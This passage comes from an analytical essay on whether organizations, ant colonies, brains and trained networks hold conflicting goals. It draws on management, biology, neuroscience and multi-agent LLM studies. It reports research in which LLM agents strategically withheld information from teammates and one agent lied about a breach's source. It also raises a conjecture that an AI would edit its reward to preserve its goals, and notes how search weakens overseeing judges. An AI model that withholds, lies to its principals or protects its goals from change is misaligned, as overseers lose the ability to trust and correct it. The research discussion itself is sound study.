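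In a short 1958 study, DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested whether managers' departments influence how they see a company's problems. They asked 23 middle managers from one large manufacturer, who were attending a training course, to read a long case about a steel company. Before any discussion, each manager wrote down what they thought was the company's most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives named the need to clarify the company's organization, compared with four of the other 18. The three people who named human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department.

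If the department had made no difference, the chance of sales executives naming sales at least this often would have been about 3.5 percent. This is fairly weak evidence, especially with so few people. Three of the five others who named sales were accountants whose work included analyzing product profitability, so the exceptions partly fit the explanation too.

The managers had little to gain from their answers, since the case concerned a different company and they were told to consider it as a whole. They were therefore probably not defending a budget. Past self-interest could still have influenced them, because a sales executive who has spent years earning commission may look for sales problems out of habit. People who find selling important may also be more likely to go into sales.

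Even a clear result would show only that the executives noticed different problems. Two doctors may notice different symptoms while both want the patient to recover. Dearborn and Simon collected the answers before the discussion, so they could not tell whether the executives still disagreed afterward. A better test would be to describe the full results of two plans, one with higher sales and the other with steadier production, and ask executives from each department which is better for the company.

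Later studies did not clearly confirm that departments narrow what managers notice. Walsh's *Selectivity and selective perception* repeated the idea of Dearborn and Simon's experiment, but measured each manager's whole career and beliefs, and found that the managers did not process information in a simple-minded way. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) repeated both studies in *The selective perception of managers revisited* and concluded that the results differed because the procedures did. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when the experimenters encouraged them to name more. Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one, so their sales executives may have been well aware of the others. Beyer and colleagues also found mostly negative links between managers' areas of experience and what they perceived, whereas we would expect positive links if people simply noticed problems in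 their own specialty.

March and Simon's mechanism is still plausible, but these experiments provide little evidence that it produces different goals, as distinct from different first thoughts.

### Ant colonies

Ant colonies come closer to being organizations whose members have no self-interest. Most workers pass on their genes only through the offspring of a queen, usually their mother. Their interests are not identical, since workers in many species can lay eggs that develop into males. But a colony moves to a new nest together, so a worker has little to gain by favoring a worse one. Communication is also limited. In the small *Temnothorax* ants that biologists often study, a scout that finds a suitable nest leads others there one at a time, and the colony commits to that nest once enough ants have gathered in it.

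Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested whether such colonies choose consistently. These ants prefer dark nests with small entrances. Suppose one nest is darker, another has a smaller entrance, and the experimenter adds a decoy that is worse than the first nest in both respects but worse than the second only in its entrance. The decoy shouldn't make the first nest more popular, because it changes neither of the original nests. Such decoys do make people and many other animals more likely to choose the first option, but they did not have this effect on the colonies.

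According to the summary of the later experiments in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, individual ants are susceptible to decoys and choose badly when they have too many options, while colonies have neither problem. Colonies also did better than individuals at a difficult perceptual task, but worse at an easy one.

Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* offers the explanation that each ant in a colony usually knows about only one nest and so can't make misleading comparisons. Decision times fit this explanation. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) point out in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* that if an animal compares its options directly, it should take longer to choose between two than to accept one. Single ants take longer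 to choose between two similar nests than between two different ones, as though they were struggling to compare them, whereas colonies take less time when the nests are similar. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* also presents a simple model that reproduces colonies' choices, in which each ant either accepts a nest and recruits others or rejects it and keeps looking.

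Such a colony can rank its options even if each worker only accepts or rejects each one. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) shows how this can happen when workers have different standards. Suppose ten ants each have a different minimum standard for nest quality, from 1 to 10. A nest of quality 7 then gets seven acceptances and a nest of quality 4 gets four. Adding a third nest changes neither number. In another species, *Myrmica kotokui*, workers' thresholds varied in this way, and colonies chose the better of two options.

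The feeding animal's parts also sent one bit each, but its choices formed a cycle, such as preferring site A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each of its parts compared two sites on a single quality, whereas each ant judges one nest as a whole. The number of acceptances gives every nest a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and ranking nests by these scores can't produce a cycle. Narrow communication is therefore not enough to make a collective plural, because what the members communicate also matters.

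Colonies are consistent only up to a point. Recruited ants go on to recruit others, which creates positive feedback. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues modeled this process in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011) and found that the strength of feedback most likely to select the best option depends on how many options there are. If the number of options changes, the group's preference can change too, even though no member has changed its view of any option.

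Colonies can also change their priorities. ASU News' *ASU scientists discover that ants, like humans, can change their priorities* describes how Takao Sasaki and Pratt gave colonies a series of choices between nests that differed in features such as the entrance. They found that experience changed how much those features mattered to the colonies. A colony may want a safe nest throughout and be learning which features help it tell nests apart, even though an observer who recorded only its choices might conclude that it had no fixed ranking.

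The ants are evidence against a strong version of C2, on which any organization with narrow communication would pursue several goals even if its members had the same interests, but they are not evidence that such an organization would have only one goal. Choosing a nest is a single kind of decision, which natural selection has had a very long time to improve, and a colony that chooses consistently between nests could still choose inconsistently between, say, food and defense.

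### Teams of language-model agents

Software engineers increasingly build teams of AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) makes plans, uses tools and sends messages. An engineer can give every agent the same instruction, and none of them has a salary or a family. (Whether an agent has really adopted the goal in its instruction is a separate question.)

Teams of LLM agents often fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of seven popular systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, none of which is a conflict of goals. One of the three groups of failures is called "inter-agent misalignment", but this means that the work went off target, for example because an agent drifted away from the task or ignored what another agent said. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) calculates that failures in this group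 occur in 53.3 percent of the 1,642 records that Cemri and colleagues released, but this is not evidence that half of the teams had conflicting goals.

The test of shared information is easy to apply to AI agents. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses a type of task that social psychologists developed for human groups. In one example, four agents have to choose where to send people in an emergency. All four are told that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. Each is also told one fact that the others are not. One is told that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam is about to release water. The third is told that a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck.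 Together, these facts make North Hill the best choice.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts. The agents could use a fact once another agent mentioned it, but they failed to ask what information others might have. This is a failure of coordination, since the problem mostly disappears when everyone has the same information. Human groups had similar trouble with three of the tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5 to 38.5 percent after discussion, but reached 60.4 percent when people had all the facts from the start.

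Agents that share a goal can also fail because they don't know one another's plans. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had developed their strategies independently often relied on incompatible conventions, much as two drivers who both want to avoid a crash might still keep to different sides of the road. An agent built on Google's Gemini recognized that any convention would be arbitrary, but chose one anyway and described it as natural. Timing causes similar trouble, and it would be odd to attribute poor timing to a difference in goals. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams found it easier to have one agent start a job and another finish it later than to act at exactly the same moment.

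Engineers can also divide the work among agents much as a firm divides it among departments. *CooperBench* (2026) gives two programming agents different features to add to the same software, and neither can see the other's assignment. In 77.3 percent of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, although compatible versions always exist. Each agent, like a department, has a narrower goal than the team. But the engineer assigned those goals, so even a persistent dispute between the agents would not show that a shared goal had split into several.

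### Agents that withhold help

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail through incompetence from competent agents that fail because they strategically pursue their own goals. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. Ten copies of the same model played a game for 20 rounds and were told to maximize the revenue of the whole system. Each copy needed four pieces of information to complete a task, and other copies held most of them. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept it.

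Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, the copies only had to share what they had and submit finished tasks, so a poor result pointed to a lack of cooperation. When the system did all the sharing, a poor result pointed to a lack of competence. The table gives results for six of the eight models. The last three columns are percentages of the number of tasks perfect play would complete.

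| Model | Requests answered | Normal game | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 108.1% | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7% | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3 | 60.1% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.0% | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

(A figure above 100 percent in the first column means that a model also sent information that nobody had requested.)

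o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and o3 did very well when the system shared information for them but very badly when they had to share it themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models actively withheld information. They also read 8,807 of the private thoughts that agents wrote before acting and found explicit strategic reasons for not cooperating, though they acknowledge that such thoughts may rationalize a choice rather than cause it. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that had cooperated poorly.

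The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is weaker than it looks. It answered 94.6 percent of requests in the normal game, and its results fell from 50.4 to 17.2 percent only when the system began to request every missing piece from every agent that held it. The copies may have been unable to handle so many messages. Withholding is a better explanation for GPT-5-mini, which answered fewer than half of the requests in the normal game.

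If some copies withheld information on purpose, they had the same instruction but did not act on the same goal. This may not support C2, because C2 is about organizations without self-interested members. The copies' thoughts and the effect of the bonus suggest that these copies treated the game as a competition and cared about their own results. The teams whose members most clearly shared a goal failed at coordination, and the teams that may have had conflicting goals may also have had self-interested members.

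All eight models date from 2025, but coordination failures persist in newer ones. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In some scenarios the agents shared an aim, such as preparing a legal document, and in others they acted for people with different interests. Agents with a shared aim often contacted nobody unless their instructions named the documents a colleague held. One agent reported that it had not received an expert's report, which it could have got by asking the teammate who had it.

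In a different scenario, an agent had private instructions to cover up the source of a security breach. It received proof of the true source and still reported a false one. Here the engineers had given the agents conflicting goals, and pooling the evidence did not remove the conflict. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that, without records of what each agent did and saw, an outsider can't tell a mistaken claim that a document is missing from a deliberate lie. Outsiders face the same problem with a company, where a department that fails to pass on information may be protecting itself, pursuing a goal it has learned to value, or unaware that anyone needs the information.

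## Does human plurality come from features that only brains have?

The bridge argument could mislead us about trained networks even if all its premises are true. People may have conflicting goals because of something peculiar to brains, such as hunger, and a network without it might have only one goal. In the earlier symbols, $X$ stood for whatever keeps a brain plural. Suppose that it has two sufficient causes, $B$, which only brains have, and $T$, which trained networks have as well:

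$$X = B \lor T$$

Finding a feature $B$ that only brains have does not by itself refute the bridge, because $T$ may also contribute. The objection succeeds only if people would not have conflicting goals without $B$. The main candidates for $B$ are innate drives, evolution, the way synapses learn, the way people compare unlike goods, and people's limited ability to change their own motives.

### Innate drives

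The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, contains separate circuits for feeding, drinking, mating and other basic needs. When a mouse runs short of food, cells called AgRP neurons become more active and make it hungry. Other neurons make it thirsty when it needs water. A mouse doesn't have to learn to want food or water, so it starts life with several things to pursue.

These circuits also affect one another. In *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks*, De Araujo Salgado, Li and colleagues (2023) studied mice that had to look for food under threat from a predator. The mice searched and ate less, by an amount that depended on the level of threat. Neurons that respond to danger suppressed the hunger neurons. But when the mice needed more calories, pathways from the hunger neurons kept them looking for food despite the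 threat.

This is good evidence that separate circuits exist and conflict, at least in mice, but much weaker evidence of goal pluralism. A mouse that eats whenever its hunger outweighs the danger, and hides otherwise, follows one rule for trading food against safety. De Araujo Salgado and colleagues suggest that the interaction promotes optimal behavior. Separate drives produce goal pluralism only if the brain settles the same conflict differently on different occasions, as it may have done in Richman and colleagues' hungry and thirsty mice.

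Engineers can give artificial systems something like drives. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) compares an animal's needs to those of a robot that has to charge its battery, control its temperature, do housework and replace its own parts. Language models usually have no such needs. Training may reward them for being both helpful and harmless, but those rewards stop when training ends. A mouse's body keeps sending it signals about food and water, so the conflict between hunger and thirst returns however the mouse last resolved it. In a network in ordinary use, any conflict has to be encoded in the connections.

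### Do separate drives protect against a faulty goal?

Separate drives may guard against pursuing one goal to excess, which would also matter to engineers. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) treat each human goal as a proxy for evolutionary fitness, meaning something that usually goes along with it. A taste for sugar, for example, once led people to nutritious food, but someone who pursues sweetness above everything else will get ill. They argue that many goals in balance approximate fitness better than any one of them pursued to excess, and they regard addiction as the brain being stuck on a single goal.

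Suppose an animal has ten hours a day to divide between finding food and watching for predators, and its chance of survival is proportional to $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the hours it spends on each. If it cares only about food, it spends all ten hours on it and $xy$ is 0, but if it also cares about safety and divides the day equally, $xy$ is 25. A single utility function can also produce an equal split, as it did for the person who bought food for themselves and a neighbor. Having two proxies for survival, each with diminishing returns, protects the animal, and a fixed ranking can include both.

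A similar reply applies when one proxy is faulty. Suppose an ordinary day scores 10 on each of three drives, while a day on a drug scores 100 on one and zero on the others. The drug day then has the higher total, 100 to 30. If each drive's contribution is capped at 10, the ordinary day comes out ahead, 30 to 10, but the capped sum still produces a single ranking. Goal pluralism might add some protection if different drives controlled behavior at different times, since a faulty drive would then be in control for only part of the day, but so would the sound ones. People have many drives and still become addicted, so the protection is far from complete.

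Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extend the argument to AI by recommending diverse systems with different objectives, which is not the same as one system with several goals. Their article is a short commentary that gathers examples, some of them about diversity of ideas, such as research in which groups did better when people worked on a problem alone before combining their solutions.

An engineer could still use the argument within one system by having several independent judges score its behavior. If each of three judges wrongly approves a harmful action 10 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three approve it only 0.1 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, all three approve it 10 percent of the time. Judges that learned from the same data probably share many errors. Even if their errors were unrelated, a capable system that searched through a million harmful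 actions would find about a thousand that all three approve, so the protection weakens as the system searches more actions.

### What evolution can specify

Natural selection acts on genomes, and a genome is too small to describe an adult brain connection by connection. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold about 6 billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 times as much space. (Genes can use one rule to wire many synapses, but then they can't set each one separately.)

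Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for lessons about AI safety, argued in a discussion of Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values* that genes build innate steering circuits, which determine what is rewarding, and that people learn their particular desires. A person may like a certain brand of chocolate, a certain river and a certain neighbor, but these desires don't each have their own gene. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

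The fear of death illustrates the difficulty. Children have to learn what death is, and different people probably store the concept in different neurons, so genes can't specify a connection between those neurons and the circuits for fear. Byrnes doubts that people have an innate fear of death, but thinks that if they do, it must arise indirectly, with the help of learning.

On this account, evolution could not give people the single goal of leaving descendants, so it gave them many rough guides, such as pain, sweetness and company. Learning turns these into thousands of desires, and nothing ensures that they all fit one ranking. This feature of brains has a fairly close counterpart in trained networks, because engineers can't write a goal directly into a network's connections. They choose the data and a way to score the results, and hope that training produces the goal they had in mind.

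Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that shard theory gives genes too small a role. He takes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner to be proposing a relatively blank slate, on which experience builds most values from a few crude rewards. He points out that human values are heritable and that the heritability of behavioral traits tends to increase between childhood and adulthood. Genes also influence the structure of the whole brain, not only its reward circuits. He adds that the argument about concepts would also imply that genes can't build a spine or a retina, since they have no access to the finished structures either.

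Pope replied that the difficulty arises when a fixed circuit has to locate a concept within a learned model of the world, which building a spine doesn't require. He said that shard theory is about how genes influence values and does not predict a particular level of heritability. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a trait. Byrnes was not surprised that heritability increases with age. A child with an innate tendency to find authoritarian ideas appealing may never hear them at home, but will probably have come across them by adulthood.

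Heritability reveals little about whether one person's goals conflict. It is the share of the variation between people that goes with variation in their genes:

$$h^2 = \frac{\text{genetic variance}}{\text{total variance}}$$

If identical twins were both torn between ambition and rest, their similarity would count as evidence that both values are heritable, but neither twin would be any less torn. A drive that everyone had to the same degree would contribute nothing to heritability, even if it were innate. The dispute still matters to the bridge argument. If Miller is right that genes shape much of the content of adult values, more of human pluralism may come from a source that networks lack, whereas networks may share more of it if Pope and Byrnes are right that people build most of their desires through learning.

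Another view is that natural selection never strongly favored consistency in brains. People have to work at being consistent, which suggests that they learn it from their culture. A forager who preferred nuts to berries, berries to roots and roots to nuts would lose little unless someone charged for each exchange. This evidence is weak, since evolution might have strongly favored consistency but run into other limits. A critic of shard theory could also point out that people want to be consistent, for example about whom to marry, and that separate learned influences don't obviously explain this.

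If this view is right, training might unify a network more than evolution unified people. But training favors consistency only where inconsistency lowers the score. A network that answers unrelated questions scores no worse if it favors speed in one answer and caution in the next. A network that works on a single project for days might undo its own work by switching like this, so training on long projects probably does more to remove such inconsistency.

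### Dopamine and gradient descent

Brains and networks also differ in how they assign credit for a result. When an event is better than expected, neurons in the midbrain typically fire in a burst and release a chemical called dopamine over a wide area. In a simplified model, the strength $w$ of a synapse then changes by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\delta\,e$$

where $\eta$ is the speed of learning, $\delta$ is the dopamine signal and $e$ is a trace of recent activity at that synapse. Many synapses receive the same $\delta$. A synapse therefore gets stronger if it was active shortly before a reward, whether or not it helped to cause it.

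Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent, which changes each connection by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network did. The derivative measures how much a small change in this connection would change the loss, so a connection that had no effect on the result stays the same.

The brain's less exact way of assigning credit could leave it with influences that serve no overall aim. If a student hums while solving a hard problem and then feels pleased with the solution, the dopamine signal may strengthen the humming as well as the method that worked. But a network that learns from reward has a similar problem. Its trainer often gives one score for a whole attempt, and training then makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including useless ones. Gradient descent can work out which connections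 produced those steps, but not which steps earned the score. A useless step tends to lose its advantage over many attempts, because it occurs in failures too. Brains and networks therefore differ in degree, and the idea that rough credit assignment gives people conflicting goals is only a conjecture.

A brain might also have several teaching signals where a network has one. If some dopamine neurons responded only to food and others only to water, hunger and thirst could train separate sets of desires with no shared score. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, investigated this in mice. One tone meant that a mouse could get food by poking its nose into one port, and another that it could get water from a different port. The mice learned what the tones meant while somewhat short of both food and water.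 The researchers then tested them after a night without food and, on other days, after a night without water.

Hungry mice earned the reward on 68 percent of food trials and 29 percent of water trials. Thirsty mice earned it on 28 percent of food trials and 70 percent of water trials. Their dopamine neurons responded to both tones whether the mice were hungry or thirsty, but more strongly to the tone that matched the need. In hungry mice, the average peak was 7.6 for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone, on a scale based on the normal variation in the signal. In thirsty mice, it was 4.4 for food and 8.4 for water.

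Both responses came mostly from the same neurons. Mamaligas and colleagues recorded individual neurons and found that 72 percent of 84 responded to both tones in hungry mice, as did 62 percent of 69 in thirsty mice. They then artificially activated the hunger neurons of mice that had plenty of food and water. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to about 6, more than in real hunger, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly.

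The results support a single teaching signal in the sense that food and water largely share the same dopamine neurons. They count against a signal that gives each outcome a fixed score. The food tone produced a response about 1.7 times as large in hungry mice as in thirsty ones, so if these responses guide learning, what the brain learns from food depends on how hungry it is. An engineer could imitate this with one formula:

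$$R = hF + tW$$

where $F$ and $W$ are the amounts of food and water, and $h$ and $t$ are the current levels of hunger and thirst. The learner receives a single number, $R$, but the best way to increase it changes with its needs. Mamaligas and colleagues think that the adjustment probably happens before the signal reaches the bodies of the dopamine neurons, because making a neuron more excitable in general would increase its response to both tones. In the formula, too, the weighting comes before the total.

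In this respect, brains are more like networks than the objection implies. However, Mamaligas and colleagues measured responses to tones that the mice already knew, not changes at synapses, and they could not follow individual neurons between days when the mice were hungry and days when they were thirsty. They also cite earlier work in which largely separate groups of dopamine neurons responded after animals swallowed food and after they swallowed water. The brain may therefore have one signal for an expected reward and several for the reward's effects on the body.

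### What a single loss guarantees

Even a learner with one fixed teaching signal need not end up with one goal. Suppose an engineer trains a robot to be fast and quiet by minimizing

$$L = L_{\text{slow}} + 3L_{\text{noise}}$$

A change that reduces the loss for slowness by 2 and increases the loss for noise by 1 lowers the total by 1, so it makes the robot better by the engineer's standard. Training therefore weighs speed against noise at a fixed rate. If training found the lowest possible loss, the robot would make the trade-offs that the formula implies in every training situation.

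But the formula belongs to the training process, and the robot need not contain anything like it. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes between using a scale of value to learn and using one to decide. A single loss guarantees a common scale only for learning. In policy gradient methods, a type of reinforcement learning, the learner uses its total reward to adjust how likely it is to take each action. After training, it can act on these likelihoods without estimating the value of anything. A program that has learned to play rock, paper, scissors this way may contain only an instruction to choose each option a third of the time.

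It also leaves some trade-offs unsettled. Suppose the robot trains in a warehouse where nobody can hear it, and in a nursery where there is never any hurry. It can get a perfect score either by being fast in warehouses and quiet in nurseries, or by maximizing $s + \lambda q$, where $s$ is speed and $q$ is quietness, for any positive $\lambda$. These policies differ only when the robot finds a baby asleep in a warehouse. The engineer's formula gives noise three times the weight of slowness, but the robot never trained in a situation where that weight mattered. It might choose speed if it notices the shelves first and quiet if it notices the baby first, in which case it has no fixed ranking of the two.

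Training on many tasks can therefore leave a network with several goals, even if the engineer adds all the losses together. Training with several reward terms can do the same, unless the network often has to trade one term against another. Training in stages may also produce several goals. Engineers usually train a language model to predict text before they train it with rewards, so no single loss covers its whole history, and dispositions from the first stage may survive in situations that are rare in the second. Byrnes points out that people's innate rewards also change with age, for example when puberty increases the sex drive.

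Some training losses require a network to reproduce conflicting preferences. For example, to predict the diaries of one person who wants a quiet life and another who wants a public career, a network has to model both preferences. This doesn't show that the network has either goal, since a novelist can write both characters without sharing their goals.

Shard theorists conclude that inner conflict is normal in any sophisticated system that learns from reward. In an extreme version of their argument, a network has three layers, each handling a different rewarded task, and training changes each layer only in response to its own task. Each layer learns to promote only what its task rewarded. Pope accepts that real networks don't divide so neatly and that real credit assignment is noisy. The robot example suggests, more narrowly, that conflict is likely to survive between goals that seldom competed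 in training. Goals that competed every day under fixed weights should be much closer to a single ranking.

### Is there a common currency for unlike goods?

People regularly choose between goods as different as money and company. Neuroeconomists such as Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argue that the brain compares them using a common currency, a single internal scale of value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that economic models assume such a scale because internally consistent choices require one. If the brain has one and networks don't, we might expect networks to be less unified than people.

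A fair amount of evidence supports the scale. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and in some neighboring areas increases with the value people place on money, smells, faces and scenery. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), a review skeptical of a common currency, describes an experiment in which part of this region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), neurons in this region also respond less to a smell once an animal has drunk its fill of the associated juice.

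Activity that matches value might not cause choices, so researchers have also disabled the orbitofrontal cortex. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that rats kept making the same economic choices. But Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, concluded that the region contributes to comparing options. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results of such experiments as conflicting and notes that several other brain regions also represent value. The brain could therefore have a common currency that is spread across several regions.

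Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not calculate economic values at all. As Sripada summarizes their case, some kinds of learning produce actions without estimating values, and different systems in the brain may produce outputs that can't be compared. People also use shortcuts, such as choosing the option that is better on the most important feature. Other critics say that a common currency implies fixed exchange rates, but people's preferences change with seemingly irrelevant features of the situation.

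Sripada answers that the brain can compare systems when it can't compare their outputs. Suppose one system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another only recommends B. The brain can still compare the systems' past accuracy and the effort each one takes, and follow the better one. He makes a similar point about shortcuts, which people seem to choose based on how well they work. He concedes that someone using a shortcut doesn't choose directly by overall value, and that the evidence for his account of how people select shortcuts and systems is not decisive.

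Sripada's reply about changing preferences matters most here. Suppose two job candidates are equally attractive, A because of personality and B because of work ethic. The employer's attention moves between these qualities at random, so each candidate wins half of the time. Then a third candidate, very similar to A, applies. B still wins when attention falls on work ethic, but A and the newcomer split the other half, so A wins only a quarter of the time. Sripada argues that this can happen even if the employer compares all three on one scale, because attention affects what the employer adds up on that scale.

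So a common currency would not ensure a fixed ranking of outcomes. The brain might convert everything into one scale each time but use different weights on different occasions. Levy and Glimcher could be right about brains, and people could still have goal pluralism. The employer is a weak example of goal pluralism, since someone who is almost indifferent between A and B loses little by choosing inconsistently.

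Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of compositional control*, studied how people change the weights on two goals from moment to moment. In their game, 50 healthy people and 19 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains used a joystick to chase fleeing prey. There were usually two to choose from, the more valuable prey was faster, and catching either one ended the round. Chericoni and colleagues modeled each person's movements as

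$$u = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_2$$

where $u_1$ is the movement that would be best for catching the first prey, $u_2$ is the best movement for catching the second, and $w$ can change at any moment.

People spent around 40 percent of the time in a blend, with $w$ between 0.15 and 0.85. The model fitted their behavior better than one in which they pursued only one prey at a time, and better than one that combined information about both prey before choosing a movement. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, became more active just before people switched from one prey to the other. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex was more closely related to the current values of the prey.

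The experiment is fairly good evidence that a brain can serve two goals by mixing two controllers, one for each goal. Chericoni and colleagues warn that their models overlap, so the comparison shows only which of them fits best. Hayden was a senior researcher on the study, so it is not independent of the case against economic values. It is also limited evidence of goal pluralism, because catching either prey earned points. Someone who only wanted points might also head between two prey until one became easier to catch.

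Trained networks could easily have something similar. A language model scores every possible next word on one scale, but the scores rank words rather than outcomes. Different parts of the network can add to a word's score, and the context can change how much each part adds. This arrangement doesn't require the model's choices to fit one ranking of outcomes, although training might produce such a ranking.

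### Editing one's own motives

A person who notices a conflict between two motives usually can't delete either one. In the discussion of Miller's essay, Byrnes points out that adults can't rewrite their own brainstems, which contain part of the innate steering circuits. He also says that most people don't try to keep their values from changing and wouldn't know how to. People therefore have to rely on indirect methods, such as hiding the biscuits or avoiding a friend who gambles. Drugs that reduce appetite are a partial exception.

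Miller suspects that the reward circuits resist change because, if experience could easily rewire what people want, others would exploit this. For instance, parents and strangers alike would find it easier to make children obedient. Evolution could plausibly have protected innate drives for this reason, though Miller offers the idea only as a hunch. If he is right, the protection also preserves conflicts that a person would prefer to remove.

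A network in ordinary use can't change its own connections either, but its developers can. They can copy it, test the copy and train it further, which nobody can do to a person. A network that helped train its successor might gain some of the same power. Shard theorists have suggested that a very capable AI with access to its own reward function would use it to preserve the goals it already had. If those goals conflicted, they might require different edits, so access alone would not unify them, though it would remove one of the obstacles that people face.

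None of the five features is both clearly enough to explain human pluralism and clearly absent from trained networks. Bodily drives come closest, because they keep renewing conflicts and most networks have no equivalent. Among these features, brains and networks are most alike in how they acquire goals.

| Feature of brains | How it could keep goals in conflict | Evidence that it does | Counterpart in trained networks |
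|---|---|---|---|
| Separate innate drives | The body keeps renewing each need | Strong for separate circuits, weak for the lack of a fixed ranking | Partial: several reward terms, but usually only during training |
| Evolution | Genes supply rough guides, which learning turns into many desires | Plausible, but researchers disagree about how much genes shape values | Close: engineers can't write in goals directly either, but may select harder for consistency |
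| Learning from dopamine | Reward strengthens whatever was active beforehand | A conjecture, and food and water largely share one dopamine signal | Partial: one score for a whole attempt also rewards useless steps |
| Choice among unlike goods | The weights on different goals change with attention and context | Fairly good for changing weights, mixed for a common currency | Likely for goals that seldom competed in training |
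| Little power of self-editing | People can't remove a motive that conflicts with another | Good that the limit exists, little on what would happen without it | Similar in ordinary use, but developers can retrain the network |

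## Do people become more unified as they grow more capable or reflect more?

The dispute about AI is over whether systems move toward a single goal as they become more capable. The fact that people have several goals doesn't settle it, because people may not be capable enough to end up with one. More informative evidence would be whether people's goals conflict less as they grow up, whether goals conflict less in people who reason better, and whether thinking hard about what one wants reduces the conflict.

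### Consistency in children

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids* (2001), gave a simple version of the revealed-preference test to 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 economics undergraduates (about 21). Each participant got 11 pages, each listing three to seven combinations of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice, and circled the combination they liked best on each page. The experimenters then picked one page and gave the participant the combination they had circled on it.

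| Group | Average number of choices that violated the axiom | Participants with no violations | Average Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choices | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

The number of violations halves between ages 7 and 11 and then hardly changes. The index, which measures how serious the violations are, is about the same at all three ages, so even the youngest children lost little by contradicting themselves. Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a harder test might show more improvement after 11. But consistency doesn't seem to rise steadily throughout life, since younger adults scored higher than older ones when Choi and colleagues tested Dutch households.

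Experience may matter as well as age. Economists who ran a similar test at a sports-card show found that people who took part in the card market had nearly three fewer violations on average, even though the test involved different goods. (Consistent people may also be more likely to enjoy trading.)

At least one kind of inconsistency appears as children get older. Adults often refuse a gamble described as a chance to win more but accept an equivalent one described as a chance to lose less. Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, gave such problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The younger children paid attention to the amounts at stake, and the description did not sway them.

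### Consistency and ability

Adults of the same age differ in ability, so they provide a separate test. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues studied about 1,000 trainee truck drivers at an American company (*Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, 2009). In one task, the trainees chose between a lottery that paid $2 or $10 and sure payments of various sizes. Anyone who prefers $4 to the lottery should also prefer $5, so as the sure payment rises, a consistent person switches from the lottery to the sure payment at most once.

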